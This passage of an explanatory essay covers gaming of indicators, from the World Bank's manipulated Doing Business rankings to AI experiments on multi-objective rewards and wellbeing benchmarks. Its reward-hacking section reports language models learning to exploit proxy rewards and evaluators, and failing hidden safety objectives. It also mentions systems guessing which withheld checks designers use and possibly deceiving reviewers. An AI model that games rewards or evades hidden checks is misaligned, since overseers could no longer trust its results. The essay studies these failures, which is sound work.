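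*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how World Bank staff raised China's ranking in the 2018 report. A final draft in October 2017 put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Its score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. The World Bank was then negotiating for more capital from its members, and Chinese officials had complained about the ranking. Under pressure from senior management, team leaders searched for data they could plausibly revise. Three changes raised China's score by almost a point and put it back at 78th. According to the investigation, the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, was directly involved. She said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (Fox Business, *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business'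 report after investigation*).

At least one of the changes was defensible on its own, because experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans. An auditor who checked only that figure might have accepted it. The change was manipulation because staff searched for changes that would raise China's rank, just as an optimizer searches for whatever raises the number it is given.

Two years later, a World Bank director told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place on a list of the most improved countries. They found Jordan's data correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. A country can meet a rank target, such as Brunei's for the HDI, through a rival's fall as well as through its own improvement.

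The rankings could also stop tracking what firms experienced. In India, the World Bank scored only Mumbai and Delhi, which gave the government a reason to concentrate reforms there. *Doing Business in India* (Lillehaugen and Vaishnav, 2017) compared the scores with surveys of manufacturers.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Days for an electricity connection, Doing Business | 102 | about 50 |
| Days for an electricity connection, firms | 55 | about 50 |
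| Days for a construction permit, Doing Business | 190 | 190 |
| Days for a construction permit, firms | 31 | 52 |

The official wait for electricity halved, while the wait firms reported hardly changed. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two surveys asked slightly different questions and covered many more places than the rankings did, and only 158 to 220 firms answered about electricity. But Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett made similar comparisons in over 100 countries and found much larger differences between firms in the same country than between the typical firms of different countries, a spread that no single national figure could reflect.

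The World Bank's evaluators reported in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022) that the rankings motivated governments to reform, and that agencies set up to improve a rank sometimes went on to broader reforms. But they advised against using such indicators as explicit objectives for the bank's projects.

### AI models that exploit their rewards

Experiments on AI can isolate these failures better, because researchers can write both the proxy and the true objective. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. They rewarded a proxy and used the true objective only to check the results. Two of eight ready-made models learned to exploit the proxy. When they first trained models on a set of examples that included such exploits, all of these models learned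 to exploit the proxy within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended up doing so over 96% of the time.

More training on rewards may make exploitation more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. Exploitation rates were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained further with reinforcement learning, according to the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review warns against generalizing from one model family.

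Capability also seems to affect how often models exploit their evaluators. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its evaluator 8% of the time, and base models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. The larger models were also better at predicting what the evaluator would accept.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to studying the problem of omitted indicators. Leading models scored well on the reward they could observe but worse on hidden safety objectives, and further reinforcement learning didn't fix this.

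National statistics would be harder for a system to tamper with than a scoring script, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often it would game a wellbeing index. The six models in *Countdown-Code* that never learned to exploit their proxy are also evidence against the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that such exploitation is inevitable. But the experiments do show that a system can do very well on its stated objective while failing at the real one, and that people who see only the stated objective would not notice.

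### Which specifications limit the damage

Choosing a different formula for the measured dimensions doesn't protect community life in the example. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all lead to 0.58 for each measured dimension and zero for community life. So does a mean with floors of 0.50 under the three measured scores. Using Pareto dominance instead doesn't help either, because each row of the table dominates the one before it on every measured indicator.

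A target that gives no credit above 0.50 does better. Once the system reaches 0.50, it has no reason to sacrifice community life for a higher score, though it still has no reason to protect it.

A geometric mean or a floor stops a system from sacrificing one *measured* dimension for another, provided the scores are accurate. These rules also change which scores are worth inflating. The table shows how much policy A's result rises if someone overstates one of its scores by 0.10.

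| Rule | Health overstated | Income overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Geometric mean | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.100 |

Aggregation rules that most reward improvement in the weakest dimension also give the largest reward for faking that improvement. This is a problem for the HDI because UNDP, which publishes it, says that official income data miss much of what the poorest economies produce.

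With a hard floor, a small lie can determine whether a policy is allowed. If the floor is 0.65, overstating policy B's income by 0.05 is enough to get it allowed. Poverty cutoffs create the same temptation to misreport, and so did the ambulance target, where recorded times bunched just under eight minutes.

Income poses a further problem because UNDP regards it as a means, not an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes an optimizer stay there instead of continuing to the final goal. A system rewarded for income could likewise keep accumulating it without using it to improve people's lives.

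A longer dashboard helps if people can make up for a missing attribute with others. For example, if people value 32 attributes in the same way as the four in the example above, and the dashboard omits one, full optimization leaves true value 1.6% below its best level, compared with 13% when one of four is missing. If people can't live without the missing attribute, as with clean water, a dashboard of 31 indicators fails as badly as one of three.

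Each new indicator is also another number that can be falsified. English hospitals had about 50 targets, yet a study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. The ratings left out most aspects of quality because they were hard to measure. Adding an indicator protects what it measures only if improving it is easier than falsifying the number. A short dashboard with well-audited data may therefore be safer than a long one without enough staff to check it.

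### Indicators the optimizer does not see

Designers can also withhold some indicators from the system and use them to check its work. The patient survey served as this kind of check on English hospitals, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. Hospitals were judged on their own records, so there was no reason for the survey results to drift in the same direction, and comparing the two revealed a gap of 19 percentage points. Such a gap shows that something is wrong but not what. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so someone still has to investigate.

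A withheld indicator can detect manipulation if it measures the same thing as the optimized indicator but from an independent source. If it measures something closer to what people want, such as the time from first referral to treatment, it can detect that the optimized indicator has stopped tracking what they want. It can detect that an attribute has been sacrificed only if somebody thought to measure that attribute.

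It also loses value each time designers use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a survey has a standard error of one point, and designers test 20 equally good versions and keep the one with the best result. That version will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. They need a fresh survey to find out how good it is, and another each time they choose again.

Keeping an indicator secret is harder. A capable system may guess which surveys its designers will consult, much as the larger models predicted what their evaluator would accept. Governments also have good reasons to publish how they judge public services. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance but not the exact checks, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not whether they are switched on.

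Bevan and Hood illustrate the problem with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of death rates could have identified him in 1988, but a doctor who knew the threshold could have stayed below it. They therefore want unannounced inspections as well as statistics. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip from a member of staff during a visit.

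## Experiments with AI systems trained on several objectives

Researchers have tested AI systems on several of the kinds of specification compared so far, including composites, thresholds, adjustable weights and constraints.

### One reward or several

In reinforcement learning, a system usually receives a single number, or *scalar*, as its reward after each action, and it learns to maximize the total. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the reward is a *vector*, a list with one number for each objective. The system learns to predict how much of each reward an action will bring, and a separate rule, such as a weighted sum or a floor, uses those predictions to choose the action.

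*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximizing a scalar reward in a complex environment is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games, received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it learned openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues argued that a scalar reward can also cover multiple objectives, since it can represent weighted combinations of them as well as an aversion to risk.

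In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted sums can't select some good options, such as policy B. They also argued that a scalar can't represent a strict priority, such as putting safety first and using performance only to break ties, and that a system trained on a scalar has little information to help it adapt when people's priorities change.

The objection to weighted sums doesn't rule out all scalars. The minimum score is also a scalar, and it selects B. The main difficulty is that reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. If health improves only in odd years and income only in even years, the geometric mean of each year's gains is always zero, even though both indicators keep rising. Designers can avoid this by rewarding each year's change in the geometric mean of the indicators' levels, because those changes add up to the total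 improvement in that mean.

The argument about changing priorities is stronger. Suppose a system has learned only the arithmetic means of policies A and C, which are 0.700 and 0.683. If the government raises the weight on income to 0.40, A scores 0.660 and C scores 0.700, but nobody can calculate these new scores from the two means. A system that has learned the separate health, education and income scores can switch to C at once.

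Vamplew and colleagues build on this with a procedure in which the system learns the best behaviour for every trade-off people might want. People select a trade-off, review the results, and then adjust it or add an objective. The system can also report what it gave up, and refer a decision to people when it encounters an unfamiliar conflict. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. They acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its reviewers.

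The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what could produce intelligence, and their hypothesis could be true even if no one can write a scalar reward that is safe to maximize. For a wellbeing objective, it matters more whether someone can write such a reward.

### A tax planner with a composite objective

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated government to set income taxes. Four or ten simulated people gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. They differ in building skill, and each learns to maximize a utility that rises with income after tax and falls with work. The planner sets the rates for seven tax brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and shares the revenue equally among everyone. It learns at the same time as they do, and in the main experiments its objective is a product:

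objective = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total amount of money people have earned. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The toughest comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where the formula is optimal, the planner learned nearly the same taxes. In the full simulation, it outperformed the formula by over 12% with four people and 8.6% with ten, even though Zheng and colleagues had tuned the formula to perform as well as possible. The formula assumes that people's responses to taxes don't affect one another. But in the simulation, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone from the poorest people when taxed more, which lowered their incomes.

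An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in an economy without taxes. Multiplying 1.47 by 0.89 gives 1.31, so the objective, equality times productivity, was about 31% higher. As in the HDI, the same percentage change in either component has the same effect on the product. Raising productivity to a power greater than one would give it more weight, but the learned taxes would still score higher than no taxes unless productivity counted more than about 3.3 times as much as equality.

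The choice of objective changed other rankings. Zheng and colleagues also used an average of people's utilities that gave more weight to the poor. The Saez taxes always scored higher than a schedule modelled on US federal taxes on that average, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten people. That product also leaves out how hard people work, so the planner gets no credit for giving them more free time.

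High earners in the simulation learned to game the taxes by alternating between years of high and low income, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still did well because this happened during its training, when it could adjust the rates in response. A government can't count on a simulation to reveal every such trick in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function and on people responding only through the actions that the simulation allows. The simulated people can't emigrate or hide income, for example.

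The planner's tax schedule had its highest rates in the middle brackets and lower rates on both sides. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy, and that the economies were too complex for an intuitive explanation of the taxes. Without such an explanation, a finance minister would have a hard time defending the rates.

### Floors and ceilings in a model of the Earth

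*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning system given a social floor and a planetary ceiling, much like a two-indicator version of the Doughnut. The simpler of the paper's two models tracks carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Carbon must stay below 345 gigatonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. The system can slow economic growth, promote renewables through taxes and subsidies, do both or do neither.

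The experiments compared two rewards. The *survival reward* is 1 for every period the world is inside both limits and 0 otherwise. The *distance reward* is larger the further the world is from the limits.

After enough training, the distance reward always led to an economy that ran on renewables and stayed inside the limits without further intervention. The survival reward sometimes led to the same outcome, but sometimes to an economy that still used fossil fuels and stayed close to the limits. That economy could no longer switch to the renewable outcome, and the system had to keep intervening forever to avoid a breach. Both outcomes earn the same survival reward, so training on it did not favor the renewable one.

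The distance reward reintroduces the problems of a composite index. Strnad and colleagues measured each distance relative to today's distance from that limit, which puts carbon and dollars on a common scale, as normalization does. The reward also has no upper bound, so it favours endless growth in output. This did no harm in their model, where growth powered by renewable energy has no other downsides.

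The timing of policies also mattered. In the simpler model, the system had to slow growth and promote renewables together at first, then stop slowing growth before output fell below the floor. The second model has seven variables and a floor of $7,850 in consumption per person a year. An immediate carbon tax would have pushed consumption below that floor, so the system learned to introduce the tax later. During training, it often found plans that did nothing between years 20 and 60 and seemed safe, but exceeded the carbon ceiling after year 100. It took many more attempts to learn to act early.

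The system eventually performed about as well with only population, capital and renewable knowledge as it did with all seven variables. Errors in the data were much more damaging than missing variables, and in the more complex model, random noise could greatly reduce performance.

### Replacing a threshold with a curve

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a smooth alternative to a threshold. It transforms the value *x* of each objective and adds up the results:

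*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Losses count for more than gains, and the difference grows steeply with the size of the loss. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of about 594.

They compared this curve with a plain sum and with a rule that first brings a safety objective up to a threshold and then maximizes performance. The tasks were small grid worlds where the quickest route causes damage, such as pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. The table shows average scores during learning. These scores include penalties for lasting damage. The system never received those penalties, so they are much like an indicator that designers withhold.

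| Task | Plain sum | Threshold | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry bottles that can break | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Carry unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Go through doors and close them | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Get past a box without trapping it | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

The curve did better than the threshold on three tasks and far worse on the fourth. On those three, the two rules did equally well once learning was over, so the curve's advantage was faster learning. That matters if the system is learning in the real world, where its mistakes affect people.

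Scores in the box task also depended heavily on the units of the safety reward, even though the task itself stayed the same. When Smith and colleagues multiplied that reward by 10, the curve's score rose from −10.29 to 10.92. When they divided it by 10, the threshold rule's score fell from 10.76 to −14.95. Designers who use a curve do not have to choose a threshold, but they still have to choose the scale, and a poor choice can hurt performance just as much.

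### Language models that overshoot their targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold several indicators steady using only instructions and feedback, with no further training. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task 10 times, for 100 steps each time. The models saw a separate reward for each objective and the full history of their actions.

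Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep a single quantity near a target. When they had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often kept both near the target for a while and then drove one far past it. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended with the second quantity almost 11,000 above its target. It had kept adding units despite the penalties for exceeding the target. On the second-to-last step, it earned 325 points for adding 325 units and lost almost 110,000 for being so far over.

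In another task, the models divided 10 units between two objectives at each step, with diminishing returns to each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly, then put all 10 units into one objective from step 11 onwards. Its last 10 units added about 0.9 points, while the penalty for imbalance was 460 points. An explicit hint that balance was necessary helped, but some runs still failed in the same way.

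Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or that training on weighted sums of rewards may have taught them to favour extremes. They didn't test these explanations or report how often each failure occurred. Larger and newer models may well do better.

The experiment is still a useful warning about dashboards. Keeping indicators separate is supposed to stop a gain in one from hiding a loss in another, but here the models continued the same behavior even though the loss was visible to them. In one of the failed runs, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities reasonably close to their targets for the first 41 steps, so a test of that length would have missed the problem.

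### Weights that users can change

Many developers still train on a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training AI agents to search for information and answer questions. The reward is the accuracy of the answer plus 0.25 times the progress in finding relevant documents, both measured from 0 to 1. With this weight, a fully correct answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one, but search progress can outweigh smaller differences in accuracy. For example, an answer with an accuracy of 0.70 and no search progress gets a reward of 0.70, while one with an accuracy of 0.50 and full progress gets 0.75.

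Before using any of the candidate weights, the researchers applied several to 3,840 saved search attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the ranking of two attempts. A government could do the same with its past budgets. Officials would learn more about a weight from a list of the pairs of budgets it reverses than from the number 0.25.

Training a separate model for each set of weights quickly becomes impractical as more objectives are added. If weights can vary in steps of 10%, the number of possible settings grows as follows.

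| Objectives | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 11 | 184,756 |
| 31 | 847,660,528 |

Recent methods therefore let users change the weights after training. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the problem for language models, where developers usually train one reward model for each objective. A reward model is a program that predicts how people would rate a response. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes an approach that leaves the language model unchanged. As the model writes, a reward model for each objective scores the unfinished text, and the scores and the user's weights shift the probabilities of the next word. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) presents a similar method for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. The method combines several models,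 each tuned for one objective. The paper notes that a model tuned for one reward may do much worse on another.

Adjustable weights would suit a government that wants to see what different priorities lead to before committing to any. But most of these methods maximize a weighted sum, so no setting of the weights would produce a policy like B. *MATO* (2026), in which users describe their objectives in words such as "use concise language", points out that methods with a separate reward model for each preference also need another one for each new objective. The formulas work for any number of objectives, but that isn't evidence that a model would respond sensibly to 31 weights at once.

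### Limits on harm

Developers want language models to be helpful without being harmful, and a weighted sum allows enough helpfulness to make up for any harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) makes harm a constraint instead. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learns to score helpfulness from these comparisons, and another learns to score harm. Training then maximizes:

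average helpfulness − *λ* × (average harm − limit)

The penalty rate *λ* rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it, so *λ* moves towards the limit's shadow price. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Harm scores on prompts designed to provoke bad answers shifted downwards, although a model rather than people assigned those scores.

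The original, stricter aim was to keep every response within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to train for because it covers every response the model could give. Developers therefore limit the average instead, which allows individual responses to exceed the limit.

Suppose harmless responses have negative harm scores, harmful ones have positive scores, and the average must not exceed zero. A model that scores −0.1 on 90 responses and 0.9 on the other 10 meets this limit because its average is exactly zero, although one response in ten is seriously harmful. Designers can stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones by counting every negative score as zero, as the total shortfall does for floors. The average is then 0.09, which exceeds the limit.

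Training also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes a method that meets the limit with a stated probability. This guarantee doesn't cover individual responses, and it depends on the harm scores being accurate.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model is generating text. This should make it easier to tighten a limit when people find a problem, but also easier for whoever runs the system to loosen it.

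### From simulations to national statistics

Some of these findings follow from the arithmetic of the objective, so they would hold for a country too. A reward for staying inside limits gives no credit for a safety margin, whether the limits concern carbon or child mortality, and a limit on an average lets good cases make up for bad ones. The size of the gains may not carry over, since the tax planner's 12% was measured in a simulated economy of four people.

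The planner also learned from millions of simulated tax years, and Strnad and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts, many of which ended in a breach. A country can't breach its floors thousands of times in order to learn.

Delays in the data make learning even harder. Suppose health is 0.10 below its target, and each year a system raises it by the shortfall in the latest data. If the data are three years old, the system adds 0.10 four times before the first improvement appears, and health ends up 0.30 above the target. The excess uses money that other programmes needed. A system that tracks its past actions can avoid this mistake, but only if it can predict their effects.

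National indicators also depend on many things besides policy. Zheng and colleagues could run the same simulated economy under four tax systems and compare the results. A government sees only what happened under the policy it chose, and pandemics, oil prices and data revisions affect those results too. If life expectancy falls after a reform for some other reason, the system may learn to avoid a reform that helped. Judging by Strnad and colleagues' results with missing and noisy data, this is a more serious problem than a shortage of indicators.

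In practice, a system would have to train on a simulation of the country and would learn that simulation's errors. Historical data can reveal some of them, but only over the period that the data cover. In the second world-Earth model, plans that looked safe broke the carbon ceiling after more than 100 years, far longer than the 36 years that the HDI has existed.

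## Wellbeing standards, benchmarks and proposed objectives for AI

Engineers and researchers have proposed that AI developers use measures of wellbeing. Most would use them to assess AI systems, and a few would give them to systems as objectives to pursue.

The engineering association IEEE (2020) published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI products affect people. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes that companies build such measures into the systems that recommend posts and videos. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades language models' answers. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a measure called Return on Flourishing and an objective for AI systems.

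| | Dimensions | Combined | Who sets the weights | Floors | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Twelve | No | Nobody | None | Assesses a product |
| Stray | Chosen with the community | Left open | Left open | Left open | Directs an algorithm or judges its managers |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Seven | Geometric mean | Its designers | A harmful answer scores zero | Assesses a model's answers |
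| Return on Flourishing | Six | Weighted sum | Stakeholders and society | One per dimension, plus limits on losses to any group | Assesses projects and might direct systems |

### IEEE 7010

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, which sets out what organizations should do, whereas IEEE's stricter standards set out what they must do. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who were members of the group that wrote IEEE 7010, describe its five activities.

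1. Work out whom the system might affect and how, and ask those people.
2. Choose indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work, community and the environment, and put them on a dashboard.
3. Collect data before people use the system and again afterwards, from users and from similar groups.
4. Analyse the data and improve the system.
5. Repeat the process, revising the dashboard along the way.

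The organization records each indicator's source, the reasons for choosing it and any changes made to it. It doesn't have to combine the indicators or decide which matter most.

*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes a hypothetical company developing an assistant that suggests games and reading for parents and children. The assistant could help disadvantaged children in particular, but parents might spend less time with their children. If both happened, the wellbeing dashboard would show a gain and a loss, and the company would have to decide whether to keep selling the assistant.

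Havrda and Rakova support this kind of assessment but warn that metrics "inherently lead to gaming" and want a wider set of tools, including a way to identify trade-offs as they emerge. They doubt that any organization can do all this alone, and propose shared testing with governments and civil rights groups.

A company that picks its own indicators can leave out ones that might make it look bad. Consulting the people affected makes this harder. But the company may revise the dashboard after seeing the results, and it has the most reason to drop an indicator that got worse. Schiff and colleagues describe recording a reason for including an indicator, but not for removing one. A rule that requires a reason in both cases would be easy to add.

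There is little evidence that IEEE 7010 has been used. Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were no case studies yet, and used hypothetical ones about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. IEEE still lists the practice as active, though its working group has no active projects. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* continues the work. It plans implementation guides, recommended indicators and pilot projects, and may also propose new standards. In its descriptions of the initiative, IEEE doesn't name any organization that has applied the practice.

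### Stray's proposal for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, often by predicting what they will click on or watch. Stray proposed that companies also use measures of community wellbeing. A company would identify and involve the affected community, choose a metric, use it to judge managers or set the algorithm's objective, and adapt to the results. Stray's examples included a news service that tries to expose readers to diverse views and a shop that accounts for the carbon footprint of what people buy.

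The proposal drew on two cases. YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook adopted wellbeing metrics in 2017. Facebook's experience also illustrates the risk of such metrics. In 2018 it began to favour posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found the change rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract many comments.

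It matters a great deal whether a company uses a metric to judge its managers or to direct its algorithm. A manager who sees the number of comments rise can read some of them and conclude that the metric no longer measures what the company wanted, whereas an algorithm that maximizes comments will keep promoting the posts that produce them.

Asking users how satisfied they are avoids this problem, but few people answer surveys. To rank every post by satisfaction, a platform has to predict the missing answers. The algorithm then maximizes predicted satisfaction, which favors posts whose predictions are too high.

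### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Hilliard and colleagues took five dimensions from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program: character, relationships, happiness, meaning and health. They added finances, which the program treats as a means of sustaining the others, and faith. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the program, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a full dimension partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. In *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, Gloo, the company that directed the work, calls itself a technology platform for "the faith ecosystem".

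The first version had 1,229 questions. About 69% had fixed answers, and many of these questions came from existing exams and AI benchmarks. The rest were open questions, such as how to build good credit or find a way back to a lost spiritual path. Language models acting as experts judged the answers to the open questions.

Each dimension has three component scores from 0 to 100. The objective score is the share of exam questions the model gets right. The subjective score is the average grade for open questions about that dimension. The tangential score is the average grade for answers to other open questions that the dimension's judge considers relevant, such as a financial answer that mentions family. The benchmark combines them in two steps:

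dimension score = (objective × subjective × tangential)^(1/3)

overall score = (product of the seven dimension scores)^(1/7)

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 28 models, at 72, and the lowest score was 44. Hilliard and colleagues set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". o3 scored 43 for faith, based on component scores of 74, 43 and 25, and between 66 and 88 on the other dimensions.

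The benchmark uses the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension cannot hide a low score in another. This made little difference to o3's overall score, which would have been 73 with an arithmetic mean.

The exam questions had a larger effect. For character, models had to say which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. Random guessing among the four possible answers would get about 25%. GPT-4o mini got 6%, which is so far below chance that something other than poor moral judgement probably explains it. Judges scored its open answers on character at 85. Guessing at random on the exam questions would have raised its character score from 34 to 56.

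Judges grade open answers with 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. Three questions about whether the answer refers to, or agrees with, the dimension's principles carry about 40% of the positive weight. The published positive weights add up to 30.25, but the formula treats 32.5 as a perfect grade, so an ideal answer would get only 93. The table of weights may contain a misprint.

A harmful answer loses 100 points, which brings its grade to zero whatever its merits. The benchmark then averages the grades, so a model's good answers can offset its harmful ones. A model that gives harmful answers to one open question in ten and scores 80 on the rest gets 72.

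### New questions and a Christian version

The table shows average scores from the first evaluation and from June 2026, when Gloo tested 36 models on a general version of the benchmark and a Christian one.

| Dimension | First version, 2025 | General version, June 2026 | Christian version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 58 | 70 | 61 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 75 |
| Faith | 35 | 80 | 50 |
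| Finances | 81 | 84 | 72 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 59 |
| Health | 72 | 81 | 75 |

Much of the rise since 2025 seems to come from changes to the benchmark. After an expert panel reviewed the questions, the developers cut them to 807 and made more than half of them open. On the revised general version in December 2025, o3 scored 84, up from 72, and GPT-4o mini scored 65, up from 53.

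*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Christian version of the benchmark. It uses the same questions and method of combining scores, but its judges play Christian experts and grade by a Christian rubric. This lowered the average score of 20 models from 78 to 61. In one example, a user asked how to forgive a close friend. An answer that recommended journaling, therapy and time scored lower than one that cited Ephesians and suggested prayer, because the first presented forgiveness as a way to feel better and the second presented it as a moral calling.

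The rubric also changed the ranking. Grok 4 tied for first on the general version with 85 but scored 63 on the Christian version, where Qwen3 235B came first with 70. Skytland and colleagues conclude that no such benchmark is neutral, and that the general version also reflects a worldview that prioritises personal autonomy and broad agreement. They are right that the general rubric needs a defence too. Comparing scores under both rubrics does at least make the value judgement visible, which a single published score would not.

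Scores can also change without a known explanation. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) reports that the faith judge classified 24% of one model's answers to other questions as relevant in December and 39% in June. Gloo doesn't know why, but notes that the judge models can change outside its control. Over the same period, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character exam fell from 83% to 37%, and GPT-5.2's score on the Christian version rose from 66 to 78. A developer who rewarded a model for a higher score could be rewarding changes in the judge.

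Gloo also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells what it calls values-based AI. In December the only system that scored higher on the Christian version than on the general one was a DeepSeek model with Gloo's guardrails. The scores may still be accurate, but Gloo's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

### From good answers to good lives

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a study following people over time to find out whether a model's advice helps them flourish. The benchmark instead measures whether another model rates the advice as good. Even if the rating is correct, the user may ignore the advice, or it may not suit their circumstances.

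The judge may also be wrong. Hilliard and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, one of the judges in the first evaluation, and it answered only 54% of the health exam questions correctly. They cite research in which model judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, and they planned to compare their judges with human experts.

The geometric mean has a different meaning here than in the HDI. A country's health, education and income scores describe the same population, so there is a case for not letting wealth make up for early deaths. The benchmark's seven scores describe a model's answers to different questions, and no user receives the average. Someone who asks only about debt is affected by the quality of the financial answers, however good or bad the answers on faith are.

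Hilliard and colleagues want developers to include wellbeing in training as well as evaluation, so it matters what training on the benchmark would encourage. A perfect score for finances would raise o3's overall score by 1.3 points, while doubling its tangential score for faith from 25 to 50 would raise it by 2.4 points. A model could improve its tangential score for faith without necessarily helping the person asking. It could put more religious content into answers about money or health, or it could remove passing references to faith, since the benchmark leaves out answers that the judge considers irrelevant.

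Trials with people can measure effects that judging single answers would miss. Ruan and colleagues cite a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot.

### ImpactBench and other work from 2026

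The MIT Media Lab and three partners launched ImpactBench in October 2026, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). The benchmark grades simulated multi-turn conversations instead of single answers. Each of its 809 metrics describes a behaviour and classes it as beneficial or harmful. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports tests of ten models in 48,540 conversations.

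The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting people's own learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Averaging the two scores would let helpfulness make up for harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' rankings changed with the choice of weights, as country rankings do.

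They also checked their judge against human experts. It agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is useful evidence about the grading, but the users in the conversations were simulated.

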